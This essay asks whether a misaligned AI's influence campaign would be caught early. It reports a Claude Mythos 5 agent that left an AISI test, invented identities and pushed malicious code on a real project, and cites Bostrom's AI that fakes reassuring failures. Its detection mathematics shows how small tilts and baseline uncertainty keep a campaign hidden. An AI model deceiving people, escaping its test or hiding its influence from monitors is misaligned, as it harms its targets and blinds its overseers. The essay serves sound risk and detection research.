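# Whether Sustained AI Influence Campaigns Would Be Detected Early Enough to Give Warning

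## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

An influence campaign is an organised effort to change what people believe or do, usually by people who conceal their part in it. During the Cold War, intelligence services ran such campaigns with forgeries and leaked documents. Today much of this activity takes place on social media, where a small staff can post from many fake accounts. Social media companies search for these accounts and remove them. They use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for accounts that work together while misleading others about who is behind them.

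Language models have made this work cheaper, and AI agents (models that take many steps on their own, using tools and stored memory) may take over more of it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of such agents that have persistent identities, coordinate towards a shared objective and need little human oversight. A person still picks that objective, but suppose the AI had aims of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI system as misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. A misaligned system might seek power by persuading people to give it more freedom and less supervision. Would anyone find out early enough for the discovery to serve as a warning?

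*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it was in control. It cites a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers saw at least a 50 percent chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

### Treacherous turns, premature failures and warning shots

The best-known reason for pessimism is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to strike without warning. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do that only by being useful and pleasant. Later it works out that electrodes in the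 pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better, and it hides this idea until nobody can resist. For most of its existence this AI has no plot, so an investigator who read every message from its early years would not find one.

The opposite outcome is a premature failure, in which a misaligned AI makes its attempt before it is capable enough, and people see it and stop it. People on the LessWrong forum sometimes call this a "sordid stumble". For example, an office agent might tell the finance team one story and the legal team another in order to get wider permissions, and be caught when the two teams compare notes. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* includes a 2016 argument from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel for doubting that treacherous turns are likely. He argued that a system with limited resources will find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, since a web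 of lies rapidly gets complicated. But the point about lies draws on human experience, and software that can search a record of what it told each person does not have a human liar's trouble with memory.

A warning shot is a visible, survivable event that shows people an AI danger before a catastrophe. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, uses the term more narrowly, for a global catastrophe that lowers later risk by alarming people, and calls any event that raises concern a "warning sign". Hardly any exposed persuasion campaign would meet the Forum's definition of a warning shot, so the looser definition is more useful here.

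Whether an AI's premature failure becomes a warning shot depends on what people conclude from it. The same failure can alarm one person and look to another like a minor bug that is easily patched. The essayist Gwern made this point about the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, writing that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation" (quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*).

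### Campaigns and single acts

A single act is one conversation, post or action that needs no follow-up, such as a chatbot talking an engineer into switching off a logging tool in one afternoon's chat. A sustained influence campaign is a series of covert or deceptive acts over weeks or longer, meant to change what people believe or do.

The clearest example of a campaign aimed at very few people is the attack on xz, a widely used free compression program. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed it day by day in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, harmless improvements to the project's mailing list. The following spring the volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin, received complaints under other names, including Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, that the work was going too slowly. Collin had written openly about mental health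 problems and limited time, and "Ens" expressed sympathy and suggested handing the project on. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. The engineer Andres Freund reported it in March. The attack lasted about two years and five months, and nearly all of it was persuasion. Nothing in Cox's account suggests that an AI was involved.

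An AI has since tried something similar over a shorter period. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated network. The agents had internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, left the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval. This went on for 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). AISI calls the activity sustained, and it was more than a single act, but it was much shorter than a campaign that lasts weeks.

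### The argument in four premises

The hopeful argument about AI persuasion can be set out like this:

1. To gain power by persuasion, an AI has to take many steps on its own over a long time.
2. More steps leave more traces.
3. The traces lead people to expose the campaign before it succeeds.
4. People recognise what they have exposed as an AI pursuing its own aims, and they act on it.

If all four hold, tying persuasion to autonomy makes early, visible failures more likely. People would detect less capable systems first, and so be warned before a capable one turned against them.

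The first premise has some support. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a taxonomy of such risks, has a category for AI influence operations and notes that these behaviours often unfold over extended interactions. One of its examples is a model that quietly discredits safety objections when it talks to executives while appearing compliant to the safety engineers. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed eight researchers in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* and found them split on such scenarios, with the doubters citing monitoring and the difficulty of coordinating over long periods. But the premise is that influence has to take extended interactions, which is a stronger claim than that it often does. An AI that already advises the right executive might need only one well-judged conversation, in which case the argument would not apply.

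The second premise is close to true by definition, and the amount of risk each extra step adds has to be calculated. Its weakness is that the number of traces can grow while each one becomes less informative to an investigator. The third premise depends on investigators finding a campaign before it succeeds. If the campaign needs two years to succeed and investigators need three to find it, the premise fails, however rich the record. The fourth premise concerns the people who read the evidence rather than the AI's conduct, so better detectors alone cannot make it true.

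Moderate confidence in each of the four premises gives lower confidence that all of them hold. If each were 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, all four would hold about 41 percent of the time. But a warning does not require catching every campaign. If twenty clumsy systems each tried, and each had a one-in-ten chance of being exposed, the chance of at least one exposure would be about 88 percent. This calculation assumes that clumsy systems would try at all and that their attempts are independent, which is doubtful for copies of the same model.

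### The opposing case

The case against early detection starts from the record of human operations, some of which ran for years. OODA Loop's *The Stanford Internet Observatory and Covert Influence Operations* summarises an investigation that found covert pro-Western campaigns on social media spanning almost five years. Researchers know only about the campaigns that failed to stay hidden, and nobody can count the rest. Ladislav Bittman, who had worked in disinformation for the Eastern bloc, told the historian Thomas Rid that he estimated there were more than ten thousand individual operations during the Cold War. Even the best modern datasets include only campaigns that were discovered. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026), a study of posting patterns, acknowledges that all its comparisons concern campaigns that platforms had already detected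 and removed. Of the 944 Reddit accounts on its list for Russia's Internet Research Agency, the researchers could recover 146 and use 96.

An AI could also do better than the human record by waiting. A careful system that understood its own weakness would not start a campaign yet, so the early failures that the argument depends on would come only from careless systems. People might mistake the resulting calm for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns of this complacency and compares it to how decades without nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will always work.

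Bostrom adds a possibility that is worse for the fourth premise than silence. An AI might not care about its own survival if it expected its builders to give the next system a similar goal. It might then deliberately malfunction in an interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who studied the failure would believe they had learnt something and trust the successor more. People would then be less safe even though they had seen a failure, investigated it and acted on it.

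It is unclear how much weight the long-hidden operations deserve, because an operation that reaches few people may be easy to hide for years. Graphika, a firm that investigates online networks and worked on the pro-Western case, found that most of the posts drew no more than a handful of likes or retweets, and that only 19 percent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. An AI that meant to gain power would have to influence somebody, and that should attract attention. The xz attack weakens this argument, since its author didn't need a large audience and only had to win over one tired volunteer.

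### Trace, notice, exposure, attribution

"Detected" can mean four things, and it is easy to prove one and claim another. A campaign leaves a trace if it creates any record that someone could in principle examine, such as a timestamp, login, payment or server log. The campaign is noticed when a person sees that the record is odd or a program flags it. It is exposed when investigators find it and describe it publicly. It is attributed when someone establishes who or what was behind it.

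In the xz case, years passed between the first public evidence and anyone noticing it. In 2021 the account later tied to Jia Tan changed another public library, replacing a function with a variant that programmers had long known was less secure. Schneier (2024), in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, repeats the assessment that "No one noticed at the time". The mailing list messages from impatient strangers were also public. In 2024, only weeks passed between Freund noticing a problem and the backdoor being exposed. "Jia Tan" is almost certainly not a real person's name, and the perpetrator was still unknown when O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* appeared.

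In the Mythos 5 incident, by contrast, SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, noticed malware in the proposed code and warned the maintainer. The agent argued back from two accounts, and Demir began to doubt the finding before running the code in isolation and confirming it. Demir did not realise that the accounts were run by an AI. GitHub, which hosts the project, had suspended one of them over malicious material, and the agent had appealed.

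The attribution came separately, from AISI's security team, which saw data leaving the institute's systems through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and traced it to the test. AISI could identify the author immediately because the author was an agent it was running. If the same agent had worked from a rented server, Demir's warning would probably have led to a rejected piece of code and some banned accounts, and nothing would have shown that an AI was involved.

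Demir also had the advantage of dealing with malware, which a suspicious person can open and test. Someone who receives a long series of friendly, slanted emails may have nothing comparable to examine.

Even firm attribution does not establish motive. AISI judged that the agent did all this to complete its assigned task, and could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people. These findings are good evidence of misalignment in the broad sense of behaviour nobody intended, but much weaker evidence of an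 AI with a project of its own, which is what people would have to recognise under the fourth premise.

### False alarms and base rates

A low base rate also makes it harder to get from a trace of a campaign to noticing it. The base rate is the share of all accounts, or all operations, that really are part of a covert campaign. When it is very low, most alarms from even a good detector are false positives, meaning they flag something innocent.

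Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to a campaign. A detector catches 90 percent of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 90 campaign accounts and 9,999 ordinary ones, so a flagged account chosen at random would have less than a 1 percent chance of belonging to the campaign. If engineers cut the false alarms a hundredfold, to one ordinary account in 10,000, the detector would still flag about 100 ordinary accounts along with the 90 from the campaign.

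Ordinary accounts can be wrongly flagged. Detectors that look at when accounts post rather than what they say can mistake institutions for campaigns, because many institutions keep regular hours. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* cautions that misuse of its method could get such accounts labelled as fake. Schroeder and colleagues point to genuine grassroots movements, in which many people suddenly post about the same thing because they care about it. Detectors of coordinated accounts generally look for similarity too great to be chance, and real enthusiasm can produce that too. A platform can protect these users by demanding stronger evidence before it acts, but this gives a patient campaign more time.

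## Calculating how detection risk grows with a campaign's length

Extra time helps a slow campaign, but each extra month also gives investigators another chance to find it. The detection hazard is the probability that they will find a campaign during a given period if it was still hidden when the period began.

### A constant monthly risk

In the simplest model the detection hazard is the same every month. If it is p, a campaign gets through one month unseen with probability 1 − p, and through n months with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

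P(found by month n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If investigators had a 5 percent chance of detecting a campaign each month, they would find 26 percent of campaigns within six months, 46 percent within a year and 71 percent within two years. A campaign as long as the 29-month xz attack would have a 23 percent chance of staying hidden throughout.

The hazard is constant in this model. In practice, it could rise as records accumulate, because one clue can lead an investigator to review everything an account has posted. It could also fall, since people tend to trust an account that has been around for years.

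The model also assumes that a campaign's chance of being detected in a given month doesn't depend on whether it escaped detection in earlier months. This seems implausible for automated filters. A filter that misses a campaign in March will probably miss it again in April if nobody changes the filter, so 24 monthly checks may be only slightly more likely to catch the campaign than a single check.

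### Campaigns that differ in stealth

Real campaigns also differ in how easily they are detected. Suppose half are clumsy and face a detection hazard of 10 percent a month, while the other half are stealthy and face 0.5 percent. The average hazard starts at 5.25 percent, close to the figure used above, but the results soon differ from those for a group in which every campaign faces a 5.25 percent hazard.

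| Months | Found, if all face 5.25% | Found, if half face 10% and half 0.5% | Next month's hazard for survivors of the mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28% | 25% | 3.9% |
| 12 | 48% | 39% | 2.7% |
| 24 | 73% | 52% | 1.3% |
| 60 | 96% | 63% | 0.5% |

The average monthly risk of detection among surviving campaigns falls over time, even though each campaign's own risk stays the same. Clumsy campaigns face a 10 percent risk each month and stealthy ones 0.5 percent, so after two years only 8 percent of the clumsy campaigns remain undetected, compared with 89 percent of the stealthy ones. Long survival is therefore evidence of stealth. Each month without detection multiplies the odds that a campaign is stealthy by 0.995/0.9, or about 1.11, so 24 such months turn even odds into about eleven to one.

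Demographers have long known about this effect. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) illustrates it with people leaving prison, who reoffend at a lower rate the longer they have been out. The rate would fall even if nobody reformed, as long as the population contained two groups with different constant risks. The higher-risk people would tend to reoffend and drop out first, so the observed rate would move towards that of the lower-risk group.

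Vaupel and Yashin also warned that progress in a mixed population can look like failure. Suppose better detectors doubled the clumsy campaigns' hazard to 20 percent a month. Investigators would then find 49 percent of all campaigns in the first year instead of 39 percent. But the monthly hazard for campaigns still hidden after a year would be 1.8 percent instead of 2.7 percent. A manager who looked only at that rate would think the detectors had got worse.

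The average detection risk is a poor guide to whether the world would get a warning, because it combines clumsy campaigns with stealthy ones. Investigators would find 72 percent of the clumsy campaigns within a year, but only 11 percent of the stealthy ones within two years. The hopeful argument relies on early, visible failures like those of the clumsy campaigns. If the most capable AI systems ran the stealthy campaigns, a high overall detection rate would offer little protection against them.

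### How small deviations add up

So far the monthly hazard is an assumed number. It might arise from an investigator comparing a suspect's record with innocent behaviour.

Suppose an AI assistant in a large firm often recommends whether a person or an automated tool should handle a task, and an honest assistant would choose the tool half the time. An AI could tilt its advice to shift more of the work to machines. Over 100 recommendations, chance typically moves the number of pro-tool answers up or down by about 5 (one standard deviation). A tilt to 55 percent adds 5, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Over 10,000 recommendations, the same tilt adds 500, while chance moves the total by only about 50, so an investigator who counted the answers would easily notice the tilt.

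To be as hard to detect over 10,000 recommendations as it was over 100, the AI would have to cut its tilt to half a percentage point. That would produce 50 extra pro-tool answers, ten times the effect from a hundred times as many recommendations.

This is an instance of the square-root law. The derivation starts from the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed record if there is a campaign divided by its probability if there is none. Taking the logarithm turns the evidence from independent actions into a sum. Statisticians call the average evidence per action the relative entropy, D. Let e be the size of each action's shift away from innocent behaviour.

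1. When e is zero, D is zero, and D can never be negative. So e = 0 is the bottom of a smooth curve.
2. At the bottom of a smooth curve the slope is zero, so for small shifts D grows with the square of e. In symbols, D ≈ Je²/2, where J (the Fisher information) measures how clearly the data reveal a shift.
3. Over n independent actions the evidence is about nJe²/2.
4. To keep that below some fixed limit, e has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n.
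5. The total covert effect is n times e, so it can grow only in proportion to √n.

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved a version of this for radio in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. A sender, Alice, wants to reach Bob without a watcher, Willie, realising that she is transmitting. Willie can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a real transmission. If the probabilities of these two errors add up to nearly 1, he is doing hardly better than guessing. Bash and colleagues showed that Alice can keep that sum close to 1 while sending a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of a noisy channel, provided that she and Bob share a secret and she knows a minimum level for the noise Willie faces.

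If she tries to send more than that, then as n grows, either Willie will almost certainly detect her or Bob will no longer be able to read the message reliably. Willie can detect her without knowing how she encodes her signal, because measuring the average power is enough. Alice can still send a larger total as n grows, but her rate per use of the channel falls towards zero.

Researchers had already found the same pattern in steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent such as a photograph. In his lecture slides *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, Ker (2010) used a simple model in which the picture is a string of n random bits and the hidden message disturbs m of them. As n grows, a nearly perfect detector exists if m grows faster than √n, but every detector becomes nearly useless if m grows more slowly. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity*,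 Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008) tested three real hiding methods against four detection methods, using messages and images of various sizes, and found that the results closely matched a square-root law.

The square-root law also applies to actions, which is useful here because a persuasion campaign consists of actions rather than hidden bits. *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (2026) covers the case of someone who slips extra jobs into a server's queue while the owner watches how busy the server is. The number of jobs that can go unnoticed grows with the square root of the number of observations.

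Better surveillance reduces how much a campaign can hide, but that amount still grows with the square root of the campaign's length. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) models a watcher who can predict and subtract much of the public signal that covers Alice's. The amount Alice can send undetected remains proportional to √n, but the constant of proportionality depends on the noise left after the subtraction. A watcher who halves that noise also halves what she can send.

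### When evidence fails to accumulate

The law applies only when e is greater than zero. If covert behaviour has exactly the same distribution as innocent behaviour, observing more actions adds no evidence. Ker calls a hiding method with this property perfect, and notes that its capacity grows in proportion to the amount of data rather than to the square root of that amount. Such a method is probably unachievable for rich material. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, argued that nobody is likely to build one for digital media, because neither the hider nor the detector knows exactly what innocent media look like.

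If an AI assistant's advice matched an honest assistant's in every situation, it would have the same effect as honest advice, so perfect imitation would defeat the purpose of a persuasion campaign. A spy can hide a message in an ordinary-looking photograph because the recipient has a secret key to extract it, but the target of a persuasion campaign has no key and can react only to what the AI tells them.

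Imitation can still help a persuader who copies a sincere partisan instead of a neutral adviser. An account that posts exactly as real enthusiasts do may be persuasive, and an investigator could not identify it from its content or timing, because the deception would be about who was running it. Imitation also needs to fool only the investigator, who may see less than the target does. For example, an assistant could slant its advice in the few conversations that mattered while its overall totals looked normal.

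Uncertainty about what is normal also helps the campaign. *Bounds on Covert Capacity with Sub-Exponential Random Slot Selection* (2024) lists the watcher's uncertainty among the things that break the square-root law. In the assistant example, suppose nobody knows whether an honest assistant would choose the tool 48 percent of the time or 52. A rate of 51 percent would then not look suspicious after a hundred recommendations or after a million. Over a million recommendations, a one-point tilt produces 10,000 extra answers in the tool's favor. If the baseline were known to be exactly 50 percent, a tilt that stayed within one standard deviation would produce at most 500. This is a serious problem for new AI systems, since there may be no long record of an honest version to compare them with.

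*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013), a paper on hiding messages in noise, is cautious about the law for a related reason. It cites earlier designs that hide an amount of information proportional to n, and attributes their conflict with the law largely to disagreement over which hiding methods count as realistic. The law is best read as describing the risk to an imperfect imitator whose watcher knows the background well.

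The watcher also has to combine the records. If 100 departments each see 100 of the assistant's 10,000 recommendations, a tilt to 55 percent amounts to only one standard deviation in each department's records, but ten in the combined record. Ker describes the same kind of problem in steganography, where a sender spreads a message over many pictures and the investigator has to combine weak results from all of them. The square-root law still holds there under mild conditions, but according to Ker, researchers in 2010 did not yet know a good way to combine the results.

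### Testing a record as it grows

To give a warning, an investigator has to test the evidence as it arrives, while the campaign is still running. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a way to do this. The investigator updates the likelihood ratio after each observation. If the ratio rises above an upper threshold, the investigator concludes that something is wrong. If it drops below a lower one, the investigator clears the suspect. Otherwise, the investigator keeps watching.

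For the assistant, the investigator would start the ratio at 1 and compare a 55 percent tool rate with an honest 50 percent. Each pro-tool answer multiplies the ratio by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, and each other answer multiplies it by 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. If the upper threshold is 1,000, an AI with the full five-point tilt would reach it after about 1,400 recommendations on average and gain about 70 extra pro-tool answers by then. With half the tilt, and a test designed for that smaller tilt, it would reach the threshold after about 5,500 recommendations and gain about 140. Halving the tilt therefore quadruples the time to discovery and doubles the total effect, as the square-root law predicts.

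Repeated checks normally create false alarms, since something odd will turn up eventually. Wald's ratio avoids this because, if the assistant is honest, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the investigator watches.

That property partly solves the problem of low base rates. In the earlier example of 100 campaign accounts among a million, the odds against any one account start at about 10,000 to one. A ratio of 1,000 would reduce them to ten to one against, and a ratio of a million would make them a hundred to one in favour. Because the evidence grows by multiplication, reaching a million takes only twice as many observations as reaching 1,000, or about 2,800 in the assistant's case. Only a long campaign can supply enough evidence to overcome a base rate that is too low for any single check to overcome.

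The best-known example of such a test involves Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of his patients. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied the method retrospectively to his elderly patients, whose deaths were suspicious as a series even though one old person's death rarely is. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Sequential probability ratio test*, the analysis showed that the test could have helped to identify him well before anyone did. However, an investigator looking for an influence campaign may not know what to count, whereas these researchers knew to count deaths and could get a fair idea of how many to expect from doctors' records.

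Wald's test also works less well against a suspect that starts out honest. A year of good behaviour pushes the ratio far below 1, and the investigator may then clear the suspect and stop looking. Otherwise, evidence from a later campaign has to reverse that fall before it can trigger an alarm. Hospitals that monitor surgeons face a similar problem, because a good surgeon's results can deteriorate. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000) uses a variant of the test that looks for a change in a process. The running score in a standard chart of this kind cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good results doesn't build up and offset later bad ones. However, a chart left running for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm even about a blameless surgeon.

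### Leaks from people who know

Statistical evidence is one way for a secret to come out. Another is that somebody who is in on it talks. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how long a conspiracy could last before that happened. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, starts with N people who keep a secret, each with a probability p of giving it away in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is

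φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as the yearly rate of fatal leaks, so the probability that the secret is out after t years is

L = 1 − exp(−tφ)

If the number of people is fixed, this is the same constant-risk model, with a hazard that depends on how many people know the secret. To estimate p, Grimes used three exposed scandals and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out.

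| Case | People involved (upper estimate) | Years to exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes used the lowest estimate of the leak rate, about four leaks per million people per year. At that rate, Grimes calculated, a faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would have had a 95 percent chance of coming out within 3.7 years. To keep the risk below 5 percent, a conspiracy could have at most 1,257 members if it had to last ten years, or 125 if it had to last a century.

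Within days, readers found a mistake in Grimes's additional model of conspiracies whose members gradually die. The published curves showed the probability of exposure rising and then falling, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that Grimes had applied a formula for constant rates to changing ones. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced tφ with the sum of the changing rate over time, after which every curve rises. The main results did not change because they assumed a constant number of people.

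The estimates of p are a bigger weakness. Other commenters objected that three cases are too few, especially when one gives a value more than 50 times as high as the other two. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

In the most thorough critique, *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen objects that Grimes used only conspiracies that were exposed, which makes secrets seem more likely to leak than they are. Grimes had acknowledged this possible bias, but thought that his high estimates of how many people knew each secret more than made up for it. Those estimates are also a problem, because the figure for the surveillance programme is the NSA's entire staff. If only 300 people had really known, the estimate of p would be about a hundred times as high. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which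 is larger.

Hagen also rejects the assumption that one leak is enough. An AT&T technician and two NSA employees raised the alarm about mass surveillance before Edward Snowden did, with little effect. Snowden, unlike them, had proof. This is a strong objection, and it applies to AI warnings because a person who reports an odd pattern in a chatbot's advice may have even less evidence than they did. Hagen's argument from the Tuskegee study is weaker. The study ran for 40 years, and he says this precedent rules out dismissing a conspiracy of similar size and age. But by Grimes's own figures, a secret kept by 6,700 people has about a one in three chance of lasting 40 years, so one such case is not surprising.

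For an AI campaign, the most important number in the model is N, the number of conspirators. If an AI runs the campaign alone, there is no human conspirator to confess or defect. Even at the highest of Grimes's three leak rates, a secret kept by one person would have only a 0.25 percent chance of leaking in ten years. AI agents may give themselves away at quite different rates, which can't be estimated from Grimes's figures, and he deliberately left out discovery by outsiders. The intuition that somebody always talks is a reason to expect large human conspiracies to be exposed, but it gives little reason to expect the same of an AI working alone.

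### One large act or many small ones

Suppose an AI produces a total effect E, and the effect of each act is proportional to how far it departs from innocent behaviour. If the AI does everything in one act, the evidence is kE², where k is a constant. If it divides the work into n equal acts, each departs 1/n as far and produces kE²/n² of evidence, so the total is kE²/n. A campaign of 100 acts therefore produces one hundredth of the evidence that a single act would, even though it leaves 100 times as many traces.

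More steps do leave more traces, but on these assumptions the campaign is still the harder of the two to notice. The xz attack fits this pattern, since people noticed the backdoor but not the long persuasion that came before it.

The calculation leaves out traces that do not shrink with the size of the act. An account has to log in whether its post is mild or extreme, and a shared login address links two accounts equally well in either case. If each act adds a fixed amount of evidence c on top of the rest, the total becomes

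kE²/n + cn

The first part falls as the campaign gets longer, and the second part rises. If kE² = 4 and c = 0.01, for example, a single act produces evidence of 4.01, which multiplies the odds of guilt by about 55. Twenty acts produce a total of 0.4, the lowest for any length, which multiplies the odds by only 1.5. At 400 acts the total is back to 4.01, and any longer campaign is easier to notice than the single act. The hopeful argument therefore works best for campaigns that need many steps, when each step leaves an unavoidable trace and somebody collects the traces in one place.

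Chance discovery, like the fixed traces, makes a longer campaign more likely to be detected. If each act, large or small, has an independent 1 percent chance of being noticed by an alert person, a series of 100 acts has a 63 percent chance of being discovered.

A single act is easy to notice when it is extreme and someone checks it against a clear standard, as a programmer checks code. An act that has a large effect but looks ordinary, such as one well-judged conversation with an executive, is hard to notice because it provides almost no evidence for a statistical test.

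Investigators can also interrupt a campaign, whereas a successful single act is over by the time anyone notices it. With the threshold at 1,000, Wald's test would on average catch the assistant with the five-point tilt after about 1,400 recommendations. If the AI needed 10,000 recommendations to achieve its aim, it would be about 14 percent of the way there. If it needed only 1,000, the alarm would usually come too late.

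## Reading the traces a campaign leaves

No single observer sees a whole campaign, so each investigator can test only part of the evidence. A platform's login records show which internet addresses an account uses, but not what its owner does on other sites. Outside researchers don't have those records, but they can follow the same invented person across several sites.

### Who can see which traces

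*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides online operations into ten phases, based on the cases that Meta's threat intelligence teams handle. Operators acquire accounts, servers and other assets, disguise them, gather information about targets, make plans, test a platform's defences and take steps to evade detection. They then post without targeting anyone or approach chosen people. Some also take over other people's accounts, and many try to keep going after exposure. Few operations need all ten phases, but almost all have to get online and obtain accounts first.

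The resulting traces fall into six groups, listed here roughly in the order in which a campaign produces them.

| Trace | Examples | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and hosting | Email addresses, phone numbers, web domains, servers, payments | The companies that supply them; outsiders see some domain records |
| Account history | Creation date, former names, profile pictures, long silences | The platform; outsiders see the public part |
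| Timing | Times of posts and logins | Anyone can see when a public post appeared; only the platform sees logins |
| Links between accounts | Shared posts, hashtags, login addresses, devices | Outsiders see shared behaviour; the platform also sees shared addresses and devices |
| Content | Posts, images, drafts, requests to a chatbot | Anyone sees public posts; an AI provider sees requests and drafts |
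| Contact with targets | Private messages, emails, job offers | The target and the service that carries the message |

The earliest traces offer the most warning because they date from before the campaign publishes posts and begins to persuade people. They are also the least public. Nimmo and Hutchins could list the servers and payments behind Russia's 2016 operation to hack and leak American political emails only because US prosecutors had published the details. A hosting company usually has no reason to suspect a customer who rents a server.

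Early traces become much more useful once somebody has caught part of the operation. In a hypothetical case from Nimmo and Hutchins, investigators find that fake accounts share an unusual email provider and a particular type of computer-generated profile picture. They can then search for that combination and remove new accounts before those accounts post. This would shorten the life of a campaign's second batch of accounts, but somebody has to find the first batch by other means.

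AI companies have recently begun to observe influence campaigns too. According to Tech Monitor's report on OpenAI's early findings, operators mostly used the company's models in the middle of an operation, after acquiring social media accounts and before publishing anything. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows how much a provider can learn at that stage that isn't available to people who see only the resulting posts on X. The operators of two campaigns wrote their requests in Simplified Chinese and reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. In one campaign, they asked for comments in the voices of ordinary Americans and had ChatGPT edit work reports that described how to keep accounts alive by anticipating the platforms' enforcement.

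A provider can also connect material that looks unrelated to outsiders. In Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), OpenAI says that in one case it could link a set of tweets to a set of web articles only because it had seen how the operators used its models.

This source of evidence disappears if the operators run a model on their own computers. OpenAI notes that one Chinese programme of "cyber special operations" emphasised doing this with Chinese models that anyone can download. A provider that does see the drafts may not see where they end up. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. Companies therefore have to share what they know, within the limits of privacy law, and a detail that means little to one company may complete another's case.

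People targeted through private messages can read everything sent to them, but usually not what was sent to others. In 2020 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a fake news site, PeaceData, that recruited real freelance writers through job advertisements and emails. A writer who received a friendly message from an "editor" could not tell from that message who else had received one, or that the editor did not exist.

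### Finding accounts that act too much alike

A single campaign account often looks harmless. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, point out that its actions may not stand out unless investigators examine them together with those of its group. For example, it is normal for one account to change its username, but Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, found an abnormal pattern on Twitter in March 2017, when 23 accounts took the same username within five days.

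Their method assumes that genuine users act more or less independently of one another, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. The investigator starts with a guess about what the accounts might have in common, such as a habit of reposting the same messages, and then works through five steps:

1. Build a table that records which accounts show which features, leaving out accounts with too little activity to judge.
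2. Give more weight to rare features, because it isn't suspicious if many people repost the same celebrity.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the strongest links, which are the least likely to be chance.
5. Extract the clusters, meaning sets of accounts that the remaining links join directly or through other accounts.

Suppose there are four accounts, A to D, and eight posts they might have reposted. In the table below, 1 means the account reposted that post.

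| Post | A | B | C | D | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity video | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Storm warning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Obscure article 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Obscure article 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Obscure article 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Village fundraiser | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
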